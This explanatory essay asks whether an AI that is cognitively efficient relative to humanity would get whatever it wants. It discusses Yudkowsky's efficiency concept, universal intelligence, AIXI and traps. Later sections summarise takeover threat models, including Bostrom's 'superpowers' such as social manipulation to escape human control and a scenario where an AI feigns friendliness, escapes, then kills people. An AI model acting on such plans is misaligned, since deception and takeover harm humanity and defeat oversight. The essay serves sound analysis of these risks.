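# Does being cognitively efficient relative to humanity mean an AI gets whatever it wants?

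## What is being claimed, and what does "efficient" mean?

An AI system is efficient relative to humanity when it makes no error that people could systematically predict, and chooses no plan that people could improve on, in any domain. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first writers to argue at length that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He adapted it in the mid-2010s from the economics of share prices. Some arguments about catastrophe then take a further step, which fits on two lines:

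*Premise:* An AI system is efficient relative to humanity.

*Conclusion:* That system will get what it wants, whatever its goals and whatever holds it back.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares treat a goal as the outcome a system steers events towards, much as the chess program Stockfish steers a board towards checkmate. "Wants" is used in that sense here and implies nothing about feelings.

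An argument for catastrophe needs this step to get from what a system aims at to what actually happens. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* tries to lay out the usual case in a strong form. It claims that some superhuman systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be as bad for people as extinction, and that they "will likely be achieved". Without that last claim, a system with terrible goals could be a serious enemy and still fail. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a similar step as one possible route from power-seeking to disaster, in which a superhuman agent that attains great power will probably go on to achieve its final goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, traces six chains of argument, from four speakers, that lead from a gap in intelligence to the loss of human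 control.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the two-line version in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of their supplement. They explain efficiency at length, then warn readers against assuming they could find a winning move against a superintelligence that would prefer them gone. But their book also has a whole chapter called "We'd Lose". According to its *Resources for Chapter 6*, the topics include how AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer. People disagree about how many arguments about risk depend on efficiency. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has said he has seen very few that do.

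### The two definitions

Yudkowsky set out the concept on Arbital, a wiki he used for much of his writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* divides it into epistemic efficiency (for beliefs) and instrumental efficiency (for plans).

A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence will not know the exact figure and may be far off, but you should not expect to know beforehand that its guess will be 10% too high. The system could have done the same reasoning that led you to expect an overestimate, and it would then have corrected its figure. This argument holds only if the system can learn a model of the world at least as accurate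 as any that people or their institutions use. If people could consider a true hypothesis that the system could not, they would sometimes predict better than it does.

Instrumental efficiency is the counterpart for plans. It means that the system's plan does at least as well, by the system's own preferences, as the best plan you can think of for it. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody claims that it would follow plan X, and you notice a plan Y that yields more paperclips in expectation (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). You can conclude that the AI will not follow X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. It may not follow Y either, because it may have found a plan better than both.

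Most of the time the concept does this fairly modest job of ruling out stories in which a brilliant machine overlooks the obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which the villain tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. If much of the audience can see a surer method, a dangerously smart AI would see it too. (In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o for better methods, and it promptly gave them a long list.)

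Chess is the most familiar example of efficiency. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the sensible reaction is to look again at the board. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine had quirks that a decent amateur could spot and exploit, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. The amateur can explain the newer engine's moves only by saying that they gave it a good chance of winning, and explanations such as "it likes to move its pawn" no longer help predict what it will do.

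Several features of the definition are easy to lose sight of once "efficient" becomes a one-word description of a machine.

Efficiency is always relative to someone. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to nearly every other chess player, but not relative to Stockfish. He will make losing moves against Stockfish, and you are still in no position to tell him which ones they were. Yudkowsky calls a system "efficient" without a qualifier only if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in all domains, and he thinks such a system would almost surely be superintelligent.

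Efficiency is also specific to a domain, and a rival plan must stay within that domain to count as better. A chess player who unplugs the computer has not found a better chess move. Efficiency in one domain is no evidence of efficiency in another.

Efficiency is measured against the system's own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictors with the same information tend to converge, because their predictions are checked against the same reality, whereas good steerers can aim for any outcome. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled. To show that a system is inefficient, you would therefore have to show that it did badly by its own preferences, not just that it did something its makers hated.

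Finally, the definition takes the available options as given. It compares the plan the system chose with other plans the same system could have carried out with the same resources, information, time and physical access to the world, and against the same resistance. The system's option set is everything it could do under those constraints, including plans nobody has ever thought of. For a machine whose only link to the world is a text channel, the comparison is with what people could think of doing through that channel.

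### Markets, which are efficient, and corporations, which are not

The word "efficient" comes from the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that the prices of heavily traded assets already reflect what traders know. If a fund learns something good about Nintendo, it buys shares and pushes the price up, so by the time an ordinary investor decides that Super Mario is a hit, they can no longer profit from knowing it. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who claims to be able to repeatedly predict 10% moves over a month in the share prices of S&P 500 companies, which are large firms listed in the US, is mistaken. He wants people to be at least as sceptical of anyone who proposes to out-guess an efficient AI.

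Efficient prices can still be wrong. If a share is equally likely to be worth $60 or $140 next month, its efficient price today is $100, ignoring interest and risk. That price is certain to be off by $40, but nobody can profit from knowing this because nobody knows in which direction. Similarly, an efficient market can crash, as long as people could not reliably have predicted the crash. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that "inexploitable prices" would have been a better name, since many people associate "efficient" with wisdom or justice.

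Real markets satisfy the hypothesis only approximately. The same two authors mention friends who made good money by anticipating how the COVID lockdowns would affect shares, and they cite Warren Buffett's twelve-billion-dollar gain over six years on Bank of America. They argue that these are successes on particular occasions or with particular companies, and that someone who knew better than the market about most shares most of the time would get extremely rich very quickly. I think that is a fair defence of the analogy, but the best real-world example of efficiency relative to humanity still has known exceptions even in its own narrow domain.

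The analogy also covers only half of the concept, because a price is an estimate, not a choice between plans. Yudkowsky notes that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would be sure to design a nuclear plant at least as good as any a person could propose beforehand. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) comes closer to this in theory, for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Before each decision, competing hypotheses bid in an auction, each with a recommendation and a promised reward. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so those that promise too much run out of money, and any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent does but keeps losing the auction must have a very poor record. However, an agent that does this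 for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit.

People sometimes describe corporations as superintelligences that already exist. Yudkowsky disagrees because corporations are not efficient. A company can be inefficient even when its share price is efficient. The share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake, and often many traders had recognised the mistake for years. Buying shares does not remove the chief executive, so the traders could not profit from correcting the mistake, and it persisted.

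Size does help with some work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can divide up the job. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it would have done little better than to let its strongest player play. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that firms are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. His evidence is anecdote and general knowledge of business. That may be enough here, because a firm is not efficient if outsiders can regularly spot its mistakes.

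However, he thinks bad decisions are only part of what limits corporations. Even a better-run company would still face rival firms, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people as clever as its own staff.

### Better, optimal, powerful

An AI can be better than people at something without being efficient relative to them. A moderately stronger chess player will usually beat you, but you will still sometimes correctly spot a blunder. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts the two at separate points on a scale. A superhuman program always wins, which Yudkowsky dates to about 2006 for chess. An efficient one gains nothing from human advice, and he puts chess "somewhere around this level" in 2016, when teams of a human and a computer were starting to lose to computers alone. He asks for a citation for that, and elsewhere on the wiki he says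 that chess programs had not yet reached the point where every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. The threshold is therefore hard to date even for chess, the standard example.

A program can also play far above the human level and still not be efficient, if it occasionally makes a move that human masters can see is wrong. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a person can learn to play perfectly with a little practice, so a perfect machine is efficient without being any better than a practised human opponent.

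A system is optimal if nobody could improve on its performance. Computers achieved optimal play in draughts (checkers) in 2007. Optimal play is always efficient, but play can be efficient without being optimal, because efficiency is judged only against what people can come up with. Yudkowsky adds in *Superintelligent* that even a superintelligence, though it would play noughts and crosses optimally, could not beat a competent human at it.

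One of Yudkowsky's own images blurs this distinction if it is taken too literally. He suggests picturing a paperclip maximiser as a time machine that checks how many paperclips the future would contain after each possible output, then emits the output that leads to the most. The image is meant to stop people from arguing with an imaginary mind. Someone who pictures a mind may hope to persuade it that trading with humans is better than turning them into paperclips, while someone who pictures the time machine has to ask which future would contain more paperclips. But the time machine is optimal, and Yudkowsky warns that it is strictly more powerful than any real superintelligence. It could open a lock with a 4096-bit encryption key at once, because the right key is the output that works. He offers the image as a guide to which way an efficient system's choices will lean, and says it is a bad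 guide to how much the system can do.

Power consists of means that help with a wide range of goals, such as money, machines, allies and freedom of action. It affects how good a system's options are, whereas efficiency is how well the system picks from them. An investor with a hundred dollars might be efficient relative to every fund manager alive and still move less money than they do.

The literature often distinguishes being efficient from being able to get whatever one wants. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats efficiency as enough to use any tactic a human can think of and to anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. It lists the ability to win from great material disadvantage separately, as something that strongly superhuman abilities could bring. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) bases its argument for catastrophe on two premises about power,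 that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reviews the reasons to think AI systems might seek power separately from the reasons to think they might obtain it.

### Three things "it gets what it wants" can mean

The conclusion of the inference is ambiguous too. Suppose a taxi driver wants to get a passenger to the airport before the gate closes, and the passenger doesn't know the city.

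On the weak reading, the driver "gets what he wants" if his route is at least as good a bet as any the passenger could have suggested. This allows for bad luck. If a lorry overturns on the motorway five minutes after he joins it, and nobody in the car could have foreseen that, his choice was still as good as any the passenger could have made.

The stricter, middle reading requires the driver to do as well as anyone could have with the same car, traffic and information. Suppose a service road would save ten minutes, and he could have worked out from what he knew that it was open. If neither he nor the passenger thinks of it, he meets the weak standard but not the middle one.

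On the strong reading, the passenger reaches the gate in time. This outcome is feasible if some plan in the option set would attain the goal with high probability. If the gate closes in fifteen minutes and every route to the airport takes forty, the driver can satisfy the first two readings completely and the passenger will still miss the flight. If the airline instead holds the flight for two hours, even a driver who takes a foolish route may get her there with time to spare.

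In ordinary speech, the same sentence can express all three readings, and writers on AI move between them easily. Yudkowsky defines instrumental efficiency by comparison with the best plan people can think of, which is close to the weak reading. His time machine satisfies the middle reading. AI Impacts concludes that bad goals will likely be achieved, which is the strong reading qualified by "likely."

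The strong reading also needs a threshold for success when the goal is open-ended. An AI trying to catch a flight either catches it or doesn't, but a paperclip maximiser would always prefer more paperclips, so anyone making the claim has to say how many would count as getting what it wants. In arguments about catastrophe, the threshold is usually control over the future, or over the resources that people need to live.

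## Does the conclusion follow from the definition?

On the weak reading, the conclusion follows trivially, because it just restates instrumental efficiency: the system does at least as well as any plan people could devise for it. The middle and strong readings are stronger claims, and a little notation makes it easier to see how much stronger.

### A floor and a ceiling

Take a goal that a system either attains or doesn't, such as winning a particular lawsuit. Let V be a plan's probability of success, given everything the system knows when it chooses. Write H for the V of the best plan people can think of for the system, S for the V of the plan it chooses, and C for the highest V of any plan in its option set. Efficiency means that S is at least H. S also can't be higher than C, because the system has to choose from its option set. So:

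H ≤ S ≤ C

The definition implies only that S is somewhere between H and C. Arbital words it in terms of "utility or expected utility", but expected utility equals the probability of success if success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

C is the best available chance, which may be far lower than the chance someone would have with hindsight. Suppose the goal is to open a safe with a ten-digit code in one attempt. One of the ten billion possible codes will open it, but without any clues, each code has a V of one in ten billion, so C is one in ten billion.

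Suppose a lawyer's strategy is always at least as good as any her colleagues could suggest. This makes her efficient relative to them. She takes on three cases.

In the first case, her client confessed on film. The best strategy her colleagues can think of has a 2% chance of winning, and no strategy has more than a 5% chance. Her own chance is therefore between 2% and 5%, and she will almost certainly lose, as would a perfect lawyer. This case alone shows that the strong reading does not follow from efficiency.

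In the second, the other side has hardly any evidence, and her colleagues already know a strategy with a 90% chance of winning. Her chance is then at least 90%, and if that is high enough to count as getting what she wants, the strong reading holds. But her chance is high mostly because the case is strong, since a mediocre lawyer who took her colleagues' advice would also have a 90% chance. A comment below the Arbital article similarly concedes that, in arguments about AI, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

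In the third, everyone expects the client to lose, and the best strategy her colleagues can suggest has a 1% chance of winning. But a case built around a forgotten precedent from 1911 would have a 95% chance. If she doesn't find the precedent and goes to court with a 1% chance, she is still efficient relative to her colleagues, because none of them thought of it either.

| Best human plan (H) | Ceiling (C) | Chance of an efficient system (S) | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
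|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2% to 5% | True | Open | False |
| 90% | 90% or more | At least 90% | True | Open | True, if 90% is enough |
| 1% | 95% | 1% to 95% | True | Open | Open |

The same reasoning works for any threshold. If "gets what it wants" means at least a 90% chance of success, efficiency guarantees it only when H is at least 90%. If C is below 90%, no system can reach that threshold. If H is below 90% and C is at least 90%, an efficient system may or may not reach it. The middle reading, which requires S to equal C, follows from efficiency only when H equals C, meaning that people have already thought of a plan that can't be improved, as they have in noughts and crosses.

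Arguments about catastrophe will often resemble the third case. If nobody can describe a plan by which an AI on a locked-down server would probably defeat humanity, then H is low. The outcome then depends on how high C is and how close the system gets to it.

A defender of the inference could reply that an efficient system is unlikely to be exactly at the floor. That seems plausible, since a system whose plans are never worse than the best suggestion from eight billion people, on any subject, probably got there by being much better than them at planning. But this is a further claim about S that needs a separate argument, and it doesn't raise C. Even if the lawyer with the filmed confession were a hundred times cleverer, they would still have at most a 5% chance.

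### Good bets that lose, and goals nobody can reach

Even a high S is only a probability. Someone who wants to win the lottery and can afford one ticket may choose as well as anyone could, since every ticket has the same chance. He can still lose even though he is efficient and satisfies the middle reading.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game with better odds. The player guesses how many of two fair 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The best guess is always "one", which is right half the time, so even a perfect player wins nothing in about half the rounds.

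Repetition narrows the gap between expected and actual results. After a thousand rounds the perfect player will have close to $500. Repetition also makes unlikely plans more likely to succeed: one with a 5% chance of success has about a 90% chance of working at least once in 45 independent attempts. An AI that could keep trying to escape without consequences would therefore be in a much better position than the first row of the table suggests. (Strictly, "try 45 times" is then a plan in its option set, and C is about 90%.) This only works if the AI is free to try again after a failure, which it isn't if people catch it and switch it off.

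The difference between expected and actual results matters even more for open-ended goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser values every paperclip equally and can choose between a trillion paperclips for certain and a 1% chance of a thousand trillion. The gamble yields ten trillion on average, so the efficient choice is to take it, even though the maximiser will most likely end up with none. For such a system, H, S and C measure expected paperclips, so the definition doesn't guarantee that it is as likely to reach some threshold, such as control over the future, as it would have been under the best human plan. It might pass over a safe route to power for a risky route to more power.

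Some goals are impossible. No system can find the largest prime number, for example, because Euclid proved that there isn't one. Physics and the theory of computation rule out many more goals, discussed later. Goals that are each possible can also conflict. If one efficient system wants a certain lamp to be on at midnight and another wants it to be off, they can't both succeed. The strong reading therefore can't be true of every possible efficient system "whatever its goals and whatever holds it back", because another efficient system may be what holds it back.

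The phrase "whatever its goals" makes the inference look better than it is. Compare two statements:

*For every goal, the system's plan is at least as good as the best plan people can think of.*

*For every goal, the system's plan succeeds.*

The definition justifies "for every goal" in the first statement but not in the second, though the phrase is easy to carry over. A locksmith who is at least as good as you with every lock in the world may still be unable to open the one on your front door. Extending the comparison from chess to all domains adds more comparisons, but each is still only with the best human plan.

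### Isn't intelligence just the ability to achieve goals?

Someone might object that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a superintelligence has an enormous amount of it, then a superintelligence surely achieves its goals.

This objection relies on a respectable definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who both later worked at Google DeepMind, surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and arrived at "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They also turned the definition into a formula, which shows what "in a wide range of environments" contributes.

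In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, with the rewards over the whole run adding up to at most 1. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the rule for handing out rewards, so each environment comes with its own goal. V is now the total reward that the agent can expect in a given environment. For an environment that pays 1 for success and nothing for failure, that is the probability of success again. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

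Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate, including those that involve chance. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data.

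Υ is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments, so an agent can have a high total and still score zero in any environment that carries little weight. An environment whose shortest description is 100 bits long has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. An agent could score zero there while others get the maximum, and its total would hardly change. An environment that contains particular people, governments and data centres presumably needs a description much longer than 100 bits.

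An agent can also do very well in one environment and still have a low total. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low universal intelligence. It did extremely well in one complicated environment, which has a tiny weight in the total, and would do badly in almost every other. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been formidable, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

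Legg and Hutter note that an agent with a very high total score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. That is a good reason to take such an agent seriously in an environment we know nothing about. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed in the one environment that matters to an argument about catastrophe, where the agent wants something that people are trying to prevent.

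The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) studies the whole family of measures that use non-negative weights. You could get the guarantee by putting nearly all the weight on the conflict between an AI and humanity, since a high score would then imply that the AI wins. But you would have to know that the AI would win before you could know that it had a high score, so the definition would not help you predict the outcome.

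Legg and Hutter themselves reject the inference, using an example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If you answer yes, he gives you the note, and if you answer no, he keeps it. He then moves on to the next note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will be answering yes every time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who answers yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence consists in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, which doesn't guarantee success in any particular situation.

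### The most intelligent agent possible can do badly

When an agent fails, somebody could answer that it wasn't intelligent enough. That objection doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that has the highest possible universal intelligence. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer can calculate the weights exactly. If great intelligence led to success by definition, AIXI would succeed.

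Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it may not. Their results depend on a detail of the weights. The length of the shortest program for something depends on the programming language, which here means the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice can matter a great deal for an agent that acts, but it hardly matters for one that only makes predictions, since a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors.

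For any computable policy, however foolish, the proof constructs a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that makes AIXI stick to that policy. The prior gives a very high weight to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The ordinary mixture of all environments gets only ε times as much weight, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

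As long as AIXI follows the routine, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence counts against the threat. If it departs from the routine, its expected reward is at most ε/(1+ε), which is about 0.0099 when ε is 0.01. If following the routine has an expected reward above 0.01, AIXI will keep following it and never find out that the threat was empty. If the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones and the routine gets every third digit right, AIXI will also get a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

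An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible universal intelligence, as measured with ordinary weights. Changing the weights in the measure instead of AIXI's prior can make AIXI score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. With some choices of weights, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Hutter had shown earlier that AIXI was Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and penalize other policies. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already argued that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving software starts out with a lot of knowledge about roads and so would do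 better than AIXI on Earth.

These theorems are good evidence against the argument from the definition of intelligence, but much weaker evidence about efficient systems. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, though they say nobody has found a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior also isn't efficient relative to humanity, since anyone who saw that the threat was empty could tell AIXI how to do better.

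AIXI is impossible to run, but a simpler argument covers every agent that a computer can run. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider an agent that uses a deterministic program to choose between two actions. An environment can contain a copy of this program, use it to calculate the agent's next action, and give a reward of 1 for the other action and 0 for the predicted one. The agent then never receives any reward, although the other action would have given it the maximum at every step. An agent that acted at random would receive half the maximum on average.

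So no such program succeeds in every environment. The environment that defeats the program is contrived, and an onlooker who spotted the pattern could give the program better advice, so the program isn't efficient there. But the inference from efficiency to success was supposed to hold against any obstacle, including an opponent with a working copy of the system.

### Traps

Efficient systems can also fail in a different way. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the smallest example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell from what it knows which is which.

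If the two are equally likely, every plan has a 50% chance of success, so H, S and C are all 50%. Any agent here is therefore efficient and satisfies the middle reading, but half of them end up in Hell. More thought wouldn't help, because the agent lacks information that it can get only by taking an irreversible step.

Theorists have had trouble defining optimality so that an irreversible mistake counts as a failure. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some large class, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current situation. (In the weaker version, this only has to hold on average over time.) They point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell meets this standard, because all its actions are then equally bad and any of them is optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*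 (2019) describes the aim as making the best of whatever situation the agent finds itself in. This is close to the middle reading, applied again from the agent's new situation after each disaster.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent guaranteed to meet even this undemanding standard will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that leads to almost perfect reward forever.

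Suppose an agent is sure to do well eventually in every computable environment, and it has tried something a thousand times without benefit. Everything it has seen still fits some computable environment where the next attempt brings perfect reward forever, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every further attempt. The agent therefore keeps trying everything, including whatever might destroy it. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, its chance of surviving 500 of them is below 1%.

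The agent avoids this only if it at some point permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because a real-world agent without access to any means of destroying itself must have lost most of its freedom to act. They recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

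They also ran a small experiment on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. An agent called Mentee left its exploring to a mentor, who knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than the mentor and all three other agents, and it handed over control on only about 7% of steps.

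An efficient AI probably won't explore itself to death. People can see that jumping off a roof to find out whether one can fly is a bad idea, so an efficient system won't jump to find out. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal either. It may stop exploring once the expected benefit is too small, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

But caution can also make an agent miss a larger reward, as another of their examples shows. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever may give 1 from the start, may give nothing until some unknown later time and 1 from then on, or may never give anything. The agent initially assigns these possibilities probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, and it values each later reward slightly less than the one before. At the start, the second lever is worth testing because there is a one-in-four chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tests it at step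 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. That is too low to justify giving up the first lever's reward for another test, so the agent returns to the first lever permanently. In about one case in 103, it therefore misses out forever on a reward twice as large, even though nobody with the same information could have pointed out a mistake.

The known ways around traps all give the agent more information or more options. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero, while it asks for help less and less often. This helps with Heaven or Hell only if the mentor knows which action is which. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing when a situation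 looks too unfamiliar. This can also keep the agent out of trouble while it learns. But if everything it meets is very different from what it already knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial.

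## Why expect the more capable side to get its way?

Efficiency alone does not determine how far a system's plans surpass the best human ones. People who expect a wide margin, even when humanity resists, mostly argue from experience. Strong players beat weak ones, humans dominate other animals, and societies with better technology have conquered societies with worse technology. If an AI had a comparable lead over people, it would be rash to expect it to lose just because nobody could describe how it would win.

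### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky made the classic version of this argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose Garry Kasparov is about to play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess that either player would make the best move he himself could see. But his belief that Kasparov is better can still be tested, because he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

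His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town.

This is a good answer to people who doubt that an AI could defeat humanity because they can't see how it would. A beginner advising Kasparov couldn't suggest a plan with any real chance of beating Mr. G. For the beginner, H is close to zero, but Kasparov's own chance, S, is high. When one side is far more skilled, the other side's failure to think of a winning plan is weak evidence that there isn't one.

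The prediction still needs support. Yudkowsky lists what he has to know about his friend, which is that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He also has to assume that nobody is trying to stop the car. In chess, Mr. G is trying to stop Kasparov, but the rules limit what he can do, and the two players start with equal forces. The prediction would be less safe if Kasparov started without a queen. One commenter on the original post points out that hardly anybody knows how Kasparov wins, but his past results show that he can beat ordinary masters, so we can predict that he will.

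The same commenter compares Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on. The prediction holds because the heater is strong enough for the local weather. In a tent in Antarctica, the thermostat could switch the heater on at the right moments and the tent would still be cold.

Another commenter objected that everybody can predict a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, but nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Others replied that a barrier over the hole would keep the ball out. A driver who finds a road closed, by contrast, takes another one. So a prediction that a capable agent will succeed is only as good as the evidence that it can get around the obstacles it will meet.

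There is much less evidence that the more capable side would win a conflict between an AI and humanity than that it would win a chess match. There is no record of such a conflict at the scale of a whole civilisation. People would also start with an advantage, because they own the land, the factories, the weapons and the computers that the AI runs on. The absence of rules could help either side, since people can cut the AI's power and the AI can do things that nobody has thought of. Predicting that the AI would win therefore requires a separate reason to think that its lead in capability would outweigh its worse starting position.

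### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered such a reason in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says that an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough for it to take complete control of the world. One of his chapters describes six abilities that could produce such a lead. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, these "cognitive superpowers" are:

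- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for building weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

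An AI wouldn't have to start with all six superpowers. If it were good enough at AI research, it could give itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work, and it then quickly acquires the remaining superpowers. Next, it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't resist.

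Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with the strategizing superpower could out-plan every government, army and company put together, which is far more than efficiency requires. An AI with all six superpowers would very probably defeat humanity, but mostly because it would, by definition, already have so much of what it needs to win. It is an open question whether any AI would get that far ahead before others caught up or intervened. The rest of civilisation includes other AI systems, so if several were about equally good at hacking, none of them would have the hacking superpower.

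Bostrom also thinks that a "wise singleton" would need little capability to take over much of the accessible universe, and that human intelligence is already above the threshold. "Wise" means that the agent is patient and careful about risks to its own survival, and "singleton" means that it is internally coordinated and has no opponents. He estimates that the matter and energy within reach could support at least 10^85 computational operations, enough to run 10^58 simulated human lives.

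This claim depends mostly on the agent being unopposed, so it doesn't imply that anything as clever as a human could take over the universe. If nobody will ever interfere and there is no hurry, people can already describe plans that would probably succeed, such as building up industry for a few thousand years and then sending out probes. H is therefore high, as it was for the lawyer whose colleagues already knew a winning strategy.

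Opposition can stop an agent from doing what it could do if left alone. A burglar who could pick any lock given enough time may still fail if the owner comes home at six. Humans are above Bostrom's threshold but haven't settled another planet, and one likely reason is that they spend so much effort competing with each other. The threshold describes what an agent could do after winning a conflict with humanity, or if it never had to fight one, so we can't use it to predict who would win.

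### A lead in one or two dimensions

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage.

Their most detailed example is speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. A machine performing a billion operations a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times faster than the neuron. They use this calculation to show how fast human-style thinking could be on existing hardware, and stress that it isn't an estimate of what it would take to simulate a real neuron in full. They add that machines don't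 need to sleep and could copy themselves and trade experiences.

Their historical evidence is that groups of humans have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups. They mention the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

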